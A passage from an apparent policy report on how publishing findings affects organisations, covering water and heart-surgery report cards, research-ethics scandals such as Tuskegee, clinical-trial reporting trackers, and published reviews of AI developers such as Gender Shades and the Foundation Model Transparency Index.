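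The main doubt is whether the violation figures are reliable. Government auditors estimated that states correctly passed on only 76 per cent of health violations to the national database. If states became less likely to pass on violations at the larger systems after 1998, this would appear in the study as cleaner water. Water systems also take their own samples, and earlier research in Massachusetts found that some timed or repeated them to avoid recording a violation. Baker and colleagues could not check for this nationally because the records were on paper. Systems could also have added extra disinfectant, which kills the bacteria that alarm customers but leaves chemicals that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues ruled this out because violations involving those chemicals did not increase.

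### Heart-surgery report cards

In December 1990, New York began publishing the death rate for coronary bypass surgery at each hospital, and in 1992 it added figures for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that a hospital would not look bad just because it took difficult cases.

Early studies found that New York's bypass patients became much less likely to die, and credited the report cards. But surgeons can also lower their death rate by refusing the sickest patients. The state adjusts the rates for how sick patients are, but surgeons know more about a patient than the adjustment can capture, and a few unlucky deaths can put a good surgeon near the bottom of the list. In one survey, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates. The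 surgical death rates don't include patients who are turned away and die without an operation.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, therefore followed everyone who might have needed the operation. They used government insurance records for elderly heart-attack patients across the country from 1987 to 1994. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to choose who arrives. The researchers compared changes in treatment and health in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

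Bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 per cent healthier compared with those elsewhere, measured by their hospital care in the previous year, while heart-attack patients as a whole did not become healthier. Surgeons operated on more people, but all the additional operations went to patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Among sicker heart-attack patients, the share who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 per cent. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points under one assumption about when the report cards took effect, but did not clearly change under the other. Hospital spending rose for both groups.

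The report cards also did some good, because more of the sickest heart-attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better able to treat them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the policy left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run. Hospitals may have improved their surgery after 1994, when the study's data end.

Only two states adopted these report cards, so anything else that changed there in the early 1990s could distort the result. Dranove and colleagues repeated the analysis using only Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey for comparison. The rise in spending was no longer clear, but the harm to sicker patients remained.

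### What separates success from failure

These studies vary in quality, and nobody has tested the conditions for success by changing one at a time. Comparing the cases still gives some idea of when publication works.

| Case | What readers see | Who can act | Source of the figures | How to look better without improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA press releases | Violations and fines at a named workplace | Workers, especially with strong unions | Government inspectors | Difficult, because companies did not know the cut-off |
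| Toxics Release Inventory | Amount of each chemical | Investors, neighbours, journalists | The plants | Change the estimate or the chemical |
| Restaurant grades | One letter | Diners | County inspectors | Get a lenient inspector |
| Water reports | Violations in the past year | Mainly the system's own managers | The water systems | Sample selectively |
| Heart-surgery report cards | Adjusted death rate | Patients and the doctors who refer them | State agencies, from clinical data | Operate on healthier patients |

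A simple measure lets people compare companies without reading a technical report. Examples are a letter grade in a restaurant window and whether a company published the results of a clinical trial. But companies can also see exactly what to improve to score well, and that may not be what matters. The heart-surgery figures were clear and independently compiled, yet some patients were harmed because surgeons could improve their figures by turning people away. An AI safety grade based on a few well-known tests would give developers a similar reason to concentrate on those tests.

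Publication also depends on readers who can penalize the organization or fix the problem. Workers without bargaining power apparently could not get safer workplaces even when they read about the dangers. Businesses that buy AI services can switch developers more easily than households can switch water suppliers, as long as they can see from the report which developer does better. They have less reason to switch if the danger falls on other people, for example if the model could help someone build a weapon. In that case, staff, regulators or the developer's own managers would have to act on what was published.

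Verification matters most when the company produces the figures itself. Publishing the false readings that auditors reported under Gujarat's old rules would only have misled more people. An AI evaluator that checks a developer's records can judge the developer's figures better than a reader of the Toxics Release Inventory can judge a facility's, but only where it has seen the relevant records.

An examiner can limit gaming by measuring the whole group at risk instead of only the cases the company selects. Dranove and colleagues did this by following all heart-attack patients, not just those who had surgery. The equivalent in AI would be to start from a list of every model a developer runs, so that the developer could not improve its report by moving its riskiest work to a model outside the audit.

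## How exposure changed research ethics

Economists could estimate the effects of restaurant grades and water reports because officials recorded the same figures year after year. Nobody kept such a record of how medical researchers treated their subjects, so historians have to judge the effect of exposure from dates, letters and interviews. This evidence only partly supports the usual account that a few scandals forced medicine to reform. Some of the people with power over researchers were already preparing new rules before the best-known exposure, while others had known the facts of a study for decades and let it continue until a newspaper reported it.

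### Beecher's 22 examples

In June 1966 Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The article described 22 studies in which, Beecher wrote, researchers had risked their subjects' health or lives without warning them or asking permission. The historian David Rothman retells several in *Strangers at the Bedside* (1991). Doctors withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, and 25 of the men developed rheumatic fever. Researchers fed live hepatitis virus to residents of an institution for people with intellectual disabilities. Others injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly hospital patients without telling them what the cells were.

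According to Harkness, Lederer and Wikler in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, Beecher first presented the material to journalists, going through 18 examples in a talk at a conference paid for by a drug company in the spring of 1965. Newspapers reported on the talk, and colleagues complained that he had broken professional etiquette and made rare lapses look common. Beecher, who admitted that past work in his own laboratory was open to criticism, added 32 examples and sent the paper to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which rejected it. The *New England Journal* accepted it after several revisions had cut the list to 22.

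He chose the examples because they troubled him, so they show that respected institutions did such research but not how often. For better evidence on frequency, he checked 100 consecutive studies from 1964 in a leading journal. Twelve seemed unethical to him, though this was still only one reader's judgement of a single journal.

Beecher left out the researchers' names and all references to their papers. He said publicly that he wanted to draw attention to widespread practices rather than individuals, but privately conceded that a Harvard Law School colleague had warned him that naming the researchers could expose them to lawsuits or prosecution. The journal's editors received a fully annotated copy and vouched for its accuracy, but Beecher refused everyone else who asked for the references. He did alert the *New York Times*, *Time* and other publications that the article was coming.

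Beecher's charges were harder to test because he left out the names. Within weeks *Time* identified the doctors behind the penicillin study and printed a defence of them in *The Ethics of Human Experiments* (1966). The magazine said that when the work began in 1949, nobody knew whether penicillin was the best treatment, and that the team's own results settled the question only in 1954. Beecher's readers could not have weighed that defence because they didn't know which study he meant or when it took place, and the researchers could not answer him without identifying themselves.

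Other critics said that Beecher had judged the 1950s by the standards of a later decade. Rothman replies that if research ethics had been so undeveloped, outsiders would not have shuddered when they read about the experiments. His point is fair for 1966, but their reaction is weaker evidence of what the public would have thought in 1950.

Beecher proposed a modest remedy, which was for journals to refuse data that researchers had obtained improperly. He thought researchers should seek consent but doubted that patients could ever be fully informed, and he trusted a conscientious and compassionate investigator more than formal rules. According to Harkness and colleagues, he did not favour ethics committees, though his article later got much of the credit for creating them.

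### The rule that came before the article

The credit given to Beecher's article for the spread of rules on human research rests partly on a mistake about dates. Chen, Pather and DeLisser (2019), in *Trends in the Use of Common Words and Patient-Centric Language*, write that the article "directly resulted" in the spread of these rules, but in the same sentence they date the first of them to February 1966, four months before the article was published.

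On 8 February 1966, the US Surgeon General, William Stewart, ruled that the Public Health Service would award no grant for research on people unless the institution explained how a committee of the researcher's colleagues would review the work in advance. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, how the researcher would obtain consent, and the risks and possible medical benefits. A revision on 1 July added that committee members could have no vested interest in the project. *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (Stewart, 1966) contains the full policy.

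Frankel (1972), in *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects*, traced the decision through internal documents and interviews with the officials who made it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the part of the Service that funds most of its research, had required group review of studies on healthy volunteers at its own hospital since 1953. It did not require this of the universities it funded. Fifty-two of their departments of medicine answered a 1962 survey about such review. Nine had a written procedure, and only two of those covered clinical research in general.

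James Shannon, the director of the NIH, was disturbed when a surgeon transplanted an animal's kidney into a patient without consulting anyone at the university. Shannon had asked a group to study the problem, and in 1964 it advised the NIH not to set ethical standards itself. He found this "wholly unsatisfactory" and continued his efforts.

Publicity still played a part. The injections of cancer cells that became Beecher's seventeenth example took place in 1963 at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, partly with Public Health Service money. They were widely reported in 1964. At a meeting of the Service's advisory council in September 1965, one participant said the Service would "look pretty bad" if the case came to court, because it had no way of even knowing about such problems. That December, the council passed the resolution that led to Stewart's rule.

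So Beecher's article cannot have caused the February rule, although his 1965 talk came early enough to have contributed. The July revision followed the article by two weeks, but Frankel attributes it to institutions that kept sending a single assurance for all their research when the rule required one for each application. Frankel relied heavily on the recollections of officials, who had some reason to present the reform as their own idea. But the documents from 1964 and 1965 support the order of events.

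The rule had force because researchers needed the money. Beecher could embarrass a hospital but had no power to stop its grant. The National Academies note that the NIH could withhold funds and that it negotiated a written assurance with every institution it funded.

### Pappworth names names

Maurice Pappworth, a London physician who made his living coaching doctors for their exams, had raised the same alarm in the British press in 1962. His book *Human Guinea Pigs* (1967) criticised about 200 studies and, unlike Beecher's article, named the researchers and their institutions.

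The Royal College of Physicians did not make Pappworth a fellow until 1993, the year before he died and more than half a century after he passed its membership exam. The medical establishment resented his book, but that was probably not the only reason for the delay. Hospitals had turned him down for senior posts long before he wrote it, at least once because he was Jewish.

Harkness and colleagues judge that Beecher's gentler approach had more immediate influence than Pappworth's. But Beecher had a Harvard chair and Pappworth was an outsider, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the difference came from Pappworth's naming people.

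One of the people Pappworth named was Franz Ingelfinger, who later edited the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In *The Unethical in Medical Ethics* (1975), Ingelfinger acknowledged that he had put catheters into patients' liver veins without adequately explaining why. He wrote that people like Pappworth are essential if moral climates are to change, but he also found a serious fault in Pappworth's book. It quoted a scientist as saying that prisoners were cheaper experimental material than chimpanzees, citing a column in the *British Medical Journal*. Ingelfinger could not find the remark in the columns for the month cited, and the columnist denied having written it. By then another writer had used the quotation to open an article on research in prisons.

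Ingelfinger had an obvious grievance, which he acknowledged to his readers. His criticism is still useful because he could make it only where Pappworth had given enough detail to check. He also pointed out that Pappworth had condemned coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries that later became routine. Someone who exposes a risky practice may misjudge the value of the work even when they are right that consent was missing.

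### Tuskegee

In 1932 the Public Health Service began to follow 399 Black men with syphilis and 201 without it around Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed without treatment. The study was planned for six months but lasted 40 years. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (White, 2020) recounts that the men believed they were being treated for "bad blood" and received free examinations, meals and burial insurance. The treatments available in 1932 were toxic and cured only about 30 per cent of patients. By 1945 doctors knew that penicillin worked, but the Service left the men untreated because it decided that its data were too important to give up.

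The Service never hid the study from other doctors. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* stresses that the researchers published updates in medical journals. The first paper came out in 1936. In 1965 Irwin Schatz, a young heart specialist in Detroit, read a later paper and wrote to an author that he was astonished that doctors would let patients die of a treatable disease. The author filed the letter and did not reply.

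Peter Buxtun, who interviewed venereal disease patients for the Service in San Francisco, complained to his superiors in 1966 and 1968. In 1969 the Service brought together a panel of almost all doctors, which reviewed the study and recommended continuing it. Stewart's rule did not protect the men, because it was a condition for grants to other institutions and the Service ran this study itself.

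Buxtun, who had left the Service, eventually gave his documents to a friend at the Associated Press, whose colleague Jean Heller wrote the story. The *Washington Star* printed it on 25 July 1972, and newspapers across the country carried it the next day. The government appointed a new panel, this time with members from outside medicine, and ended the study that autumn. The Senate held hearings in 1973. On 30 May 1974 the health department issued full regulations on human research, and in July Congress passed the National Research Act, which set up a commission to work out the principles behind such rules.

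The commission's Belmont Report, completed in 1978, gives three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to obtain informed consent and to protect people who cannot give it. Beneficence requires them to keep possible harms low and possible benefits high. Justice concerns who bears the risks of research and who benefits. The commission included it in response to a study that had used poor Black men to produce knowledge for everyone else. American regulations are still based on these principles.

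The journal papers had contained the essential facts for decades, but most of their readers were specialists who wanted to know how untreated syphilis damages the heart and nerves. A reader who objected, as Schatz did, had nobody to write to except the people running the study. Heller wrote for readers who were more likely to imagine themselves as the patients, and she opened with the fact that the government had left the men untreated. Some of the men learned from the news what had been done to them, and they sued. After the civil rights movement, members of Congress also had more reason to answer for what a federal agency had done to Black citizens in Alabama.

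Medical journals were slow to take up the matter even then. Ingelfinger explained that his journal had printed little about Tuskegee because he saw "nothing ethically noble in joining the mob". He asked who could be sure they would have stood up to the Service in 1933, or even in 1953. That is a reasonable defence of the doctors who started the study, but not of those who kept it going after 1965, because Schatz and Buxtun did stand up to them.

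### Animals, and laboratories that closed their doors

Salhia and Olaiya (2020) note with some astonishment in *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* that Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act in 1966, eight years before its first law to protect human subjects. The 1966 act also followed an exposure. That February, *Life* magazine had published photographs of starving dogs held by a dealer who supplied research animals, and readers could imagine their own pets being held there.

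In 1976, Henry Spira, a New York schoolteacher, began a narrower campaign against experiments on cats at the American Museum of Natural History. For years, researchers there had damaged the cats' brains and senses to study the effect on their sexual behaviour. The NIH paid for the work and the researchers published it, so Spira could get the details from papers and grant documents. When the museum would not discuss the experiments, he organised regular pickets outside the museum, which was full of visiting families. Congressman Ed Koch toured the laboratory and described it to his colleagues, and more than a hundred of them asked the NIH to explain the grant. The museum could easily meet Spira's demand, and it stopped the experiments in 1977, but no general rule followed.

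In 1981 Alex Pacheco, a founder of the campaign group PETA, volunteered at a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland, where the psychologist Edward Taub had cut sensory nerves in monkeys' limbs to study how they might regain movement. Pacheco photographed filthy cages and untreated wounds, and in September the police seized 17 monkeys. The NIH suspended Taub's grant. A court convicted him of failing to provide proper veterinary care, but a higher court later ruled that Maryland's cruelty law did not cover federally funded research. Taub later developed a treatment from this work that helps stroke patients recover the use of an arm. Pacheco could not have foreseen that benefit, and it does not excuse leaving the monkeys' wounds untreated.

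Congress held hearings within weeks of the raid but did not change the law until December 1985. By then activists had released a second set of evidence, videotapes stolen from a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania that studied head injuries in baboons. The law required research institutions to have a committee, including a vet and at least one outsider, to inspect their animal facilities. Researchers also had to minimise pain and consider alternatives to painful procedures. This was similar to the remedy Shannon had chosen for human research 20 years earlier.

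Many laboratories drew a different lesson and became more secretive. They tightened security, screened new staff for infiltrators and stopped giving interviews. In Britain they had good reason to be afraid. After a 1997 television programme showed staff at the testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences hitting dogs, some campaigners spent years threatening and attacking people connected with the company. But secrecy also protected laboratories that had something to hide, and it meant that most of the pictures the public saw came from opponents of the laboratories.

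In May 2014, after a 2012 poll suggested that public support for animal research was falling, 72 British research organisations signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research. They promised to explain when, how and why they use animals, to give the public more chances to find out about the research, and to report on their progress each year. The concordat resembles an AI developer's system card more than an audit, because the signatories decide what to show and outsiders gain no right to enter laboratories and publish what they find.

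### Did scandal cause the reforms?

Rothman opens his history with the sentence "Change began with a whistle-blower and a scandal." Many later accounts agree. For example, *Evolution of informed consent in research* (Fons-Martinez, Murciano-Gamborino and colleagues, 2024) credits the articles by Beecher and Heller together for the American legislation of 1974.

The standard account of British research ethics is similar. *Making birth defects 'preventable'* describes hospitals setting up ethics committees in response to mounting criticism of risky experiments done without consent. Hedgecoe (2016) tested this kind of explanation in *Scandals, Ethics, and Regulatory Change in Biomedical Research*, using archives and interviews on ethics review in the National Health Service. He compared the view that outside shocks drive reform with theories in which institutions change gradually, and found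 that scandals had played a minimal role. Stewart's rule also put pressure on British hospitals. It applied to anyone who took Public Health Service money, so a hospital with an American grant had a reason to set up a committee regardless of its view of Pappworth's book.

Hedgecoe's finding concerns one country's review system, but it also fits the American rule of 1966 fairly well. The idea of group review was 13 years old by then, and the NIH had a director who wanted to enforce it and the money to do so. The scandal in Brooklyn made a rule more urgent. Without the scandal, the rule might have come later or been weaker, but the NIH was already working towards one.

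The end of the Tuskegee study is much harder to explain without publicity. In 1969 the Public Health Service reviewed nearly all the facts that Heller would later report and chose to continue. In 1972 it ended the study within months of her story. The disease, the treatment and the men's situation had not changed. Public attitudes had shifted somewhat, but that shift cannot explain why the study ended in the months after the story rather than a year before it. Few historical cases come this close to a controlled test, and this one suggests that exposure can reverse a decision after private complaints have failed.

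It explains less about how the general rules came about. The 1974 regulations built on the committees that Stewart had required in 1966, so Heller's story gave Congress and the health department a reason to strengthen an existing system. None of these histories shows how much researchers' everyday conduct improved. Frankel expressly set that question aside. A hospital could have had a committee and a consent form while its patients understood no more than before.

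### Naming, audience and timing

People who publish findings about AI developers face some of the same choices. Beecher's method shows that a writer can leave out names and still be believed if someone trustworthy has checked the evidence, as his editors did. Leaving out names spared individuals from prosecution but kept outsiders from finding errors. Pappworth's method of naming people let the accused reply but was harder on the accuser. An evaluator could combine the two methods by naming the company and the model but not the engineers, who may have had little say in the decision.

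The Tuskegee papers are a warning to evaluators who write only for other experts. A correct finding can be public for years in a technical appendix while nobody with the power to act understands it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by stating plainly what the company did, what it knew and who could be hurt. The people who might be hurt also need to hear this, because they have the strongest reason to act and may be able to sue.

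Publication also achieves more when someone has a remedy ready. Shannon could act on the Brooklyn case because his hospital had tried group review for a decade, whereas four years passed between the Silver Spring raid and the new law. Evaluators rarely control when a scandal breaks, but they can work out beforehand what they would ask a developer or legislature to do, and test the idea with a willing company.

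## Public tracking of unreported clinical trials

The Tuskegee papers were in print for decades before a journalist explained them to people who could act. Clinical trials, which test treatments on patients, often produce no paper at all. A company or university can test a drug, get a disappointing result and never publish it, so doctors read mostly about the successes. Powell-Smith, Goldacre and colleagues (2016), in *The TrialsTracker*, cite reviews which found that about half of trials went unpublished, and that trials with negative or inconclusive results were twice as likely to go unpublished.

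Researchers can also publish a trial but change which outcomes they report. Outcomes are what a trial measures, such as deaths within a year, and researchers are supposed to choose them before the trial begins. If they measure 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug, on average one will pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. Researchers who choose their outcomes afterwards can present that one as the main result and leave out the rest.

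### A list anyone can check

Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to enter a trial in a public register before the journals will consider publishing it. American and European law also requires many trials to be registered. Each entry is dated and lists the trial's planned outcomes and expected end date. Outsiders can therefore see, without needing permission, when a result is overdue or a published outcome differs from the planned one. Readers of an AI developer's system card usually have no earlier list of planned tests to compare it with, so they cannot tell whether the developer left any out.

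A computer program can do part of the checking. The first TrialsTracker downloaded the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, and picked out trials that had ended more than two years earlier and whose sponsors (the companies or institutions responsible for them) had run more than 30 trials. It then looked for results on the register and searched a database of medical papers for each trial's registration number. By October 2016 it had found no results for 11,714 of 25,927 trials, or 45 per cent. The share was 27 per cent for companies and 56 per cent for the group that includes most universities and hospitals. The website named and ranked the sponsors, and any sponsor could improve its position by publishing results.

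Other researchers had searched by hand for the results of 2,562 of the same trials, and the program disagreed with them on about a third. Its errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so a large sponsor's ranking is much more reliable than an accusation about a single trial.

### COMPare

A program could not easily detect switched outcomes, because someone has to read the paper. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) read the papers for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that require researchers to report every planned outcome and declare any change.

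For each trial, the team looked for a protocol (the detailed plan) dated before the trial began, and used the register entry if they found none. They counted a changed outcome as correct if the paper declared the change. One researcher did the first check, a second verified it, and a senior colleague repeated it. Checking each trial took between one and seven hours.

Researchers had correctly reported 76 per cent of the planned main outcomes and 55 per cent of the secondary ones. They had also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying so. The team wrote to the journal about every trial with a discrepancy, using a standard factual letter that did not speculate about motives.

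| Journal | Trials | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 online, two of them also in print |
| *British Medical Journal* | 3 | 2 | 2, online |
| *Journal of the American Medical Association* | 13 | 11 | None |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 in print, after 150 days on average |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | None |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

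The *New England Journal* replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It also said it lacked the space to print every outcome, although its trial reports included an average of 2.9 new outcomes that were not declared as new. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* objected that the letters were repetitive and vague. The team added detail to later letters, but the journal rejected those too. *Annals* published an unsigned critique and warned readers not to treat COMPare's assessments as an accurate guide to trial quality. *The Lancet* let the trial authors reply but never gave its own view.

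The editors of *Annals* made a serious argument that a plan can turn out to be wrong and researchers should be free to improve it, but CONSORT already allows this as long as researchers tell readers about the change. The editors also preferred protocols to register entries, but none of the five *Annals* trials had a public protocol from before the trial began, so outsiders could not have used protocols to check the journal's judgement.

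Twenty teams of authors replied to the 23 published letters. In a companion paper, also titled *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) judged that nearly all the replies contained inaccurate or problematic statements. One team thought it was enough to choose the outcomes before anyone saw which patients had received which drug, even if the trial had already started. Another wrote that its paper had promised to publish the missing outcomes later, but COMPare found no such promise. Others stressed how hard trials are to run.

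Some of the dispute was about how COMPare counted outcomes. It treated each date on which researchers measured something as a separate outcome, so it counted 21 undeclared outcomes in one trial of treatments for depression. The researchers who ran that trial said this exaggerated the problem. Their objection was fair for the totals, but it did not apply to the 13 trials in which at least one planned main outcome was missing altogether.

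COMPare was judging replies to its own criticism, so readers had reason to want to see its evidence. The team put its coding sheet for every trial online, where authors and editors with a strong motive to find mistakes could check it. They found two errors among 756 discrepancies, and COMPare acknowledged both. The true number may be higher, since nobody had to check every line. The *New England Journal* sent journalists a list of nine supposed errors in two assessments, and COMPare answered each one publicly. In one case, the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it. An AI evaluator could defend itself in the same way only if it published its evidence without redactions by its client.

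The letters changed little. The *British Medical Journal* formally corrected one trial's outcomes, and no other journal corrected any. In April 2016, *Annals* began requiring authors to submit protocols for publication, but it told journalists it had planned this before COMPare complained. The team had hoped to continue monitoring but gave up because of the workload and the rejections.

### The British universities

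European rules require the sponsor of a drug trial to post a summary of the results on the European register within 12 months of the trial's end. Goldacre's group built a tracker for this register as well. It only checks whether a trial ended more than a year ago and has results on the register, so it avoids the difficulty of matching trials to papers. In 2018 the group estimated that sponsors had reported about half of the trials that were due, with universities doing especially badly.

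Campaigners took the figures to Parliament, where the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry. In January 2019 its chair wrote to more than 50 universities and other public bodies, asking them to post all missing results by the summer. The committee would then hold a public hearing and ask those that had persistently failed to post results to explain why.

Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues (2022) tracked 20 major universities in *Improving clinical trial transparency at UK universities*. On average, the universities had reported results for 29 per cent of the trials whose results were due in October 2018, and 91 per cent in June 2021. These averages give a university with one due trial as much weight as Dundee, which had reported 50 of its 61 in 2018, so the first figure makes the starting point look worse than it was. Across all due trials, the share reported rose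 from 51 per cent to 93 per cent. The number of trials with results rose more steeply, from 119 to 737, partly because the tracker listed more than three times as many trials as due by 2021. Some of these had ended in the meantime, and universities had probably also corrected old entries that failed to show a trial as finished, which the tracker cannot count.

Several organisations were campaigning at once, and the universities were not randomly assigned to receive a letter, so there is no true control group. Keestra and colleagues also belonged to groups that took part in the campaign, though anyone can check their figures on the public tracker. Two comparisons help separate the possible causes.

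The first comparison is with the American register, which the letters did not mention. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Keestra, Rodgers and colleagues, 2021) found that in October 2020 universities had posted results on that register for only 166 of 1,634 due trials, or 10.2 per cent. Universities had evidently not become more willing to report results in general. But this study covered 30 universities, not the same 20, and American law required results from almost none of these trials. The low figure could therefore be due as much to the lack of a legal duty as to the lack of a letter.

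The second comparison is with 26 major research institutions elsewhere in Europe that had the same duty to report. An assessment cited by Keestra and colleagues found that they had reported, on average, about 28 per cent of their drug trials. The European register and tracker covered them too, but the British committee had not written to them. They differ from British universities in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a rule and a public ranking were not enough by themselves.

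Universities' policies improved less than their reporting of results. Keestra and colleagues scored each university's written rules out of 7, and the average rose from 2.8 in 2018 to 4.6 in 2020. Six universities still had no rule telling researchers to post the results of drug trials, although European regulations required them to be posted. Many universities may have cleared a backlog of unreported trials for the committee without changing how they handle new ones. But scores based on written rules can miss changes in practice. Imperial College London, for example, left its policy unchanged but began running workshops and sending researchers reminders.

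### Why one worked better

COMPare and the British campaign both named institutions and published their data, and both were largely right on the facts.

| | COMPare | British universities |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Guidelines that one journal denied having adopted | A regulatory requirement with a 12-month limit |
| Evidence | A letter about each trial | A league table that updates automatically |
| Deadline for a remedy | None | Summer 2019 |
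| Who could demand an answer | Nobody above the editors | A parliamentary committee |
| Remedy | Admit an error in a published paper | Post a missing summary |

The last difference probably matters as much as the others. A university could post old results without admitting wrongdoing, while an editor had to admit that the journal's checks had failed. The editors also decided whether their readers would see the complaint. An AI evaluator that reports a fault only to the developer is in much the same position as COMPare. Its position would be closer to that of the British campaigners if a legislature or a large customer took up the report and set a deadline for a response.

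### American enforcement

A 2007 US law clearly requires the sponsors of certain clinical trials to post results within a year, whether or not the results are favourable, but the government has rarely penalised anyone for failing to do so. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine these sponsors up to $15,107 a day, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices to More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026). The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website run from Oxford, has listed overdue trials by sponsor for years. It also calculates the fines the government could have collected. The institute was still updating the site in November 2026.

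The FDA first sends a "pre-notice" that gives the sponsor 30 days to comply. If the sponsor does not, the FDA can issue a formal notice and, after another 30 days, a fine. The pre-notices seem to work. *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, by the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, reports that the FDA sent only 57 of them between 2013 and 2021 and that more than 90 per cent led to compliance. The median sponsor submitted the missing information in 22 days, according to RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov*. The FDA chose which sponsors to write to, however, so others might have responded less readily.

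UAEM petitioned the FDA to send many more letters, publish them and impose fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA agreed to publish its pre-notices but would not commit to fines. By July 2026, the FDA's list in *ClinicalTrials.gov* showed eight formal notices since April 2021 and no fines. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more letters that October, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma. The FDA had earlier written to Duchesnay about a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents.

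On 30 March 2026 the agency took a broader approach and sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. FDA (2026) estimated that 29.6 per cent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the register. The agency asked for voluntary compliance, with formal action as a possible next step.

Campaigners using the tracker without such backing have achieved little so far. UAEM contacted 39 sponsors with poor records, and UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that their compliance rose by an average of only 2.17 per cent between December 2025 and March 2026. That period was only a few months, compared with more than two years in Britain, but these sponsors also had no committee waiting for their answers.

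### Files without results

Europe's new register shows that sponsors can pass a check for whether results are present without reporting complete results. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a study of the first 234 trials with results due there. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had not made full results public for the other 98. The study also found 47 documents uploaded as results that omitted data for one or more main outcomes, the number of participants, or both. Regulators had apparently not checked the documents' contents. The British figures also cover only whether results were present, and Keestra and colleagues did not assess the quality of those results.

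In *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), the European Medicines Agency and national regulators promised email reminders, closer monitoring in each country and, by the end of 2026, public counts of trials with summaries. Unless someone reads the summaries, those counts could include empty ones. Similarly, a program that checked only whether AI developers had published their system cards by release day could count empty cards.

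## How AI developers have responded to published reviews

Sponsors of clinical trials could satisfy the trackers by filing a document. Some published reviews of AI also ask only for a document, while others find faults that a company can fix only by changing its products or practices. The earliest well-documented case of companies changing a product in response to a review involved facial analysis software.

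### Named and unnamed companies

In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of commercial software that classifies people in photographs as men or women. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ on 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each product misclassified at most 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men and at least a fifth of darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to the companies before publishing them with the companies' names.

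Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results the next year in *Actionable Auditing*. They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had neither tested nor named.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | The same, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
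| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |

By then, all three named companies had released new versions that made far fewer mistakes. Amazon's error rate was close to the worst rate from the year before.

The comparison between the two groups is weaker than it looks because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving from an even worse start. Buolamwini and Gebru did not choose which companies to name at random, and most of the gap between the groups comes from Microsoft and Face++. IBM, at 17 per cent, was not far ahead of Kairos. The public responses from Microsoft and IBM, which described what each had done to correct the problem, are better evidence that the study caused the improvement.

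Both rounds used the same photographs, so a company could have improved more on this test than on faces in general. IBM had run its own test of the new version on a similar set of photographs and reported an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women. The two tests differed, but anyone who saw only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was almost solved.

Amazon disputed the results of a 2019 study that named the company. In June 2020, it banned police use of its face recognition for a year. This was a bigger change than making the product more accurate, but it came during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, which explain the timing better than the study does.

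### Scorecards

*Gender Shades* tested how products performed, whereas most scorecards of AI companies assess what the companies publish. A company can therefore raise its score by changing only its documents.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores a company out of 100 on how much it discloses about how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it.

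| Edition | Companies | Questions | Where the information came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | The researchers' search of public material | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | Reports that the companies prepared for the index | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | A revised and stricter 100 | Companies' reports, or the researchers' own search | 40 |

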